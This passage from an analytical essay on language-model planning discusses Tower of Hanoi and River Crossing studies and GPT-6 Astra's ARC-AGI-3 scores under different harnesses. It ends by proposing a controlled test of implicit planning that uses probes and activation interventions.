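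Lawsen's explanation of the Tower of Hanoi results is weaker. At about ten tokens per move, the solution for 12 discs fits within a limit of 64,000 tokens, but Lawsen acknowledges that most models failed before nine. The moves for eight discs would take only about 2,550 tokens. Lawsen suggests that the models stopped early to avoid long answers, and quotes one model's output that gives this reason. This could account for some failures, but one quotation doesn't show how many.

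Lawsen also asked several models for a program that solves the puzzle with 15 discs and reported very high accuracy in a small number of trials. The program is a standard exercise in programming courses, so the models could have recalled it. Writing it shows that they know the method, but not that they can plan or keep track of a long sequence of moves.

*A Comment On "The Illusion of Thinking"* (Khan, Madhavan and Natarajan, 2025) shows that tools can reverse some of the failures. Without tools, OpenAI's o4-mini couldn't solve River Crossing with five pairs and a three-person boat, and it sometimes declared solvable puzzles impossible. When it could run Python code, it solved a puzzle with 20 pairs and a four-person boat, switching methods after its first one failed in simulation. GPT-4o, with the same tool, gave an invalid solution.

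These case studies cover only a few conversations, but they show that access to a tool isn't enough if the model doesn't use it to check its plan. They don't show that o4-mini could have solved the larger puzzle by itself. On puzzles with up to five pairs, both models usually wrote a program that searched through the possible crossings. The program carried out the explicit search, and the models' contribution was choosing and writing it.

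### ARC-AGI-3 and the software around a model

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar turn-based games without instructions. A player has to find out the rules and the goal by acting, so recalling a known solution is less likely to work than in Blocksworld. But a low score doesn't necessarily mean poor planning, since a player may have misunderstood the game.

In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra's best score on the same private set of games was 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness (ARC Prize, *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*). A harness is the software that connects a model to a test. ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, built the Standard harness to treat all companies' models alike. It shows the model the game and carries forward only the notes the model chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves Astra's hidden reasoning between requests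 and condenses long histories, using features that OpenAI designed.

| Reasoning setting | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The two headline scores come from different reasoning settings, but the gap is still about 36 percentage points when both use the maximum setting. Since ARC Prize tested the same model both times, the gap mainly reflects differences in what the software preserved.

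The Provider Adapter gives Astra access to its earlier work, whereas the classical planner in La Malfa and colleagues' study found the plans itself. It is therefore reasonable to credit Astra with the planning decisions and the harness with much of the memory that made them possible. The lower score partly measures how well Astra takes notes, which matters to anyone who wants to use it without OpenAI's own software.

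ARC Prize also ran Astra in a third harness, PRO-LONG, where it could write and run code. Astra built maps, simulators and search programs for individual games, including one that predicted the movements of patrols in a maze. A good result in this harness therefore reflects both Astra and the programs it wrote.

None of these scores measures implicit planning. With the Standard harness, Astra wrote down plans in a compact notation, such as an ordered list of changes to two mechanisms. Astra scored 96.7% with reasoning set to "none", but it played each game over many turns and could build on its earlier output and see the result of each action. ARC Prize can't see the reasoning that the Provider Adapter preserves, but that reasoning could still be ordinary text.

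### A test that could bear on implicit planning

A suitable test could offer a model two first actions, each leading through a chain of forced steps to a prize. The prompt would list the steps in shuffled order with random names, and the model would have to name the action that leads to the larger prize. Both chains would be the same length, so nothing near the start would reveal the answer, as in a star graph. Unlike finding a path to a given target, comparing prizes would also require the model to evaluate consequences.

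To test implicit planning, researchers would have to make the model answer immediately, without tools. They would also check for hidden reasoning, as in the measurement of Astra's time horizon. They should run the same problems with reasoning switched on as well. If the model still fails, it may not have understood the task.

Researchers could check for unintended clues by removing one step from the middle of each chain. The problem would then have no answer that could be worked out, so accuracy should fall to 50%. If it stays higher, the model is using something other than the chains.

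Researchers should vary the number of steps a problem requires and publish the results for each number, not just the most steps a model can handle. With 400 new problems at each number of steps, a model that guesses between two answers will usually score between 45% and 55%. If researchers train the model themselves, they should also repeat the training from many random starting points, since a few failed runs could be chance. Even success on eight-step problems wouldn't show that the model made eight inferences in sequence, because it could have merged neighbouring steps.

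The remaining requirement is an internal check, and Huang and colleagues provide a partial example. They trained probes to predict from a model's hidden activations whether a proposed answer was valid, and compared these predictions with the model's own answers. The probes were right 66% of the time on average, and the models 50%. On questions about the result of an action, the probes reached 88%. A wrong answer therefore doesn't prove that a model lacks the relevant information, though the probes may have computed some of that information themselves.

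In the prize test, researchers could use a probe to find where the model represents the prize for each first action, then change one value so that the smaller prize becomes the larger. If the model uses these values to choose, its choice should switch, while a random change of the same size should have little effect. The change must come after the model has connected the prize with the first action, because an earlier change would be much like editing the prompt.

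Outside researchers could run the whole test on an open model. On GPT-6 Astra, they could run all of it except the internal check, which requires access that only OpenAI has.
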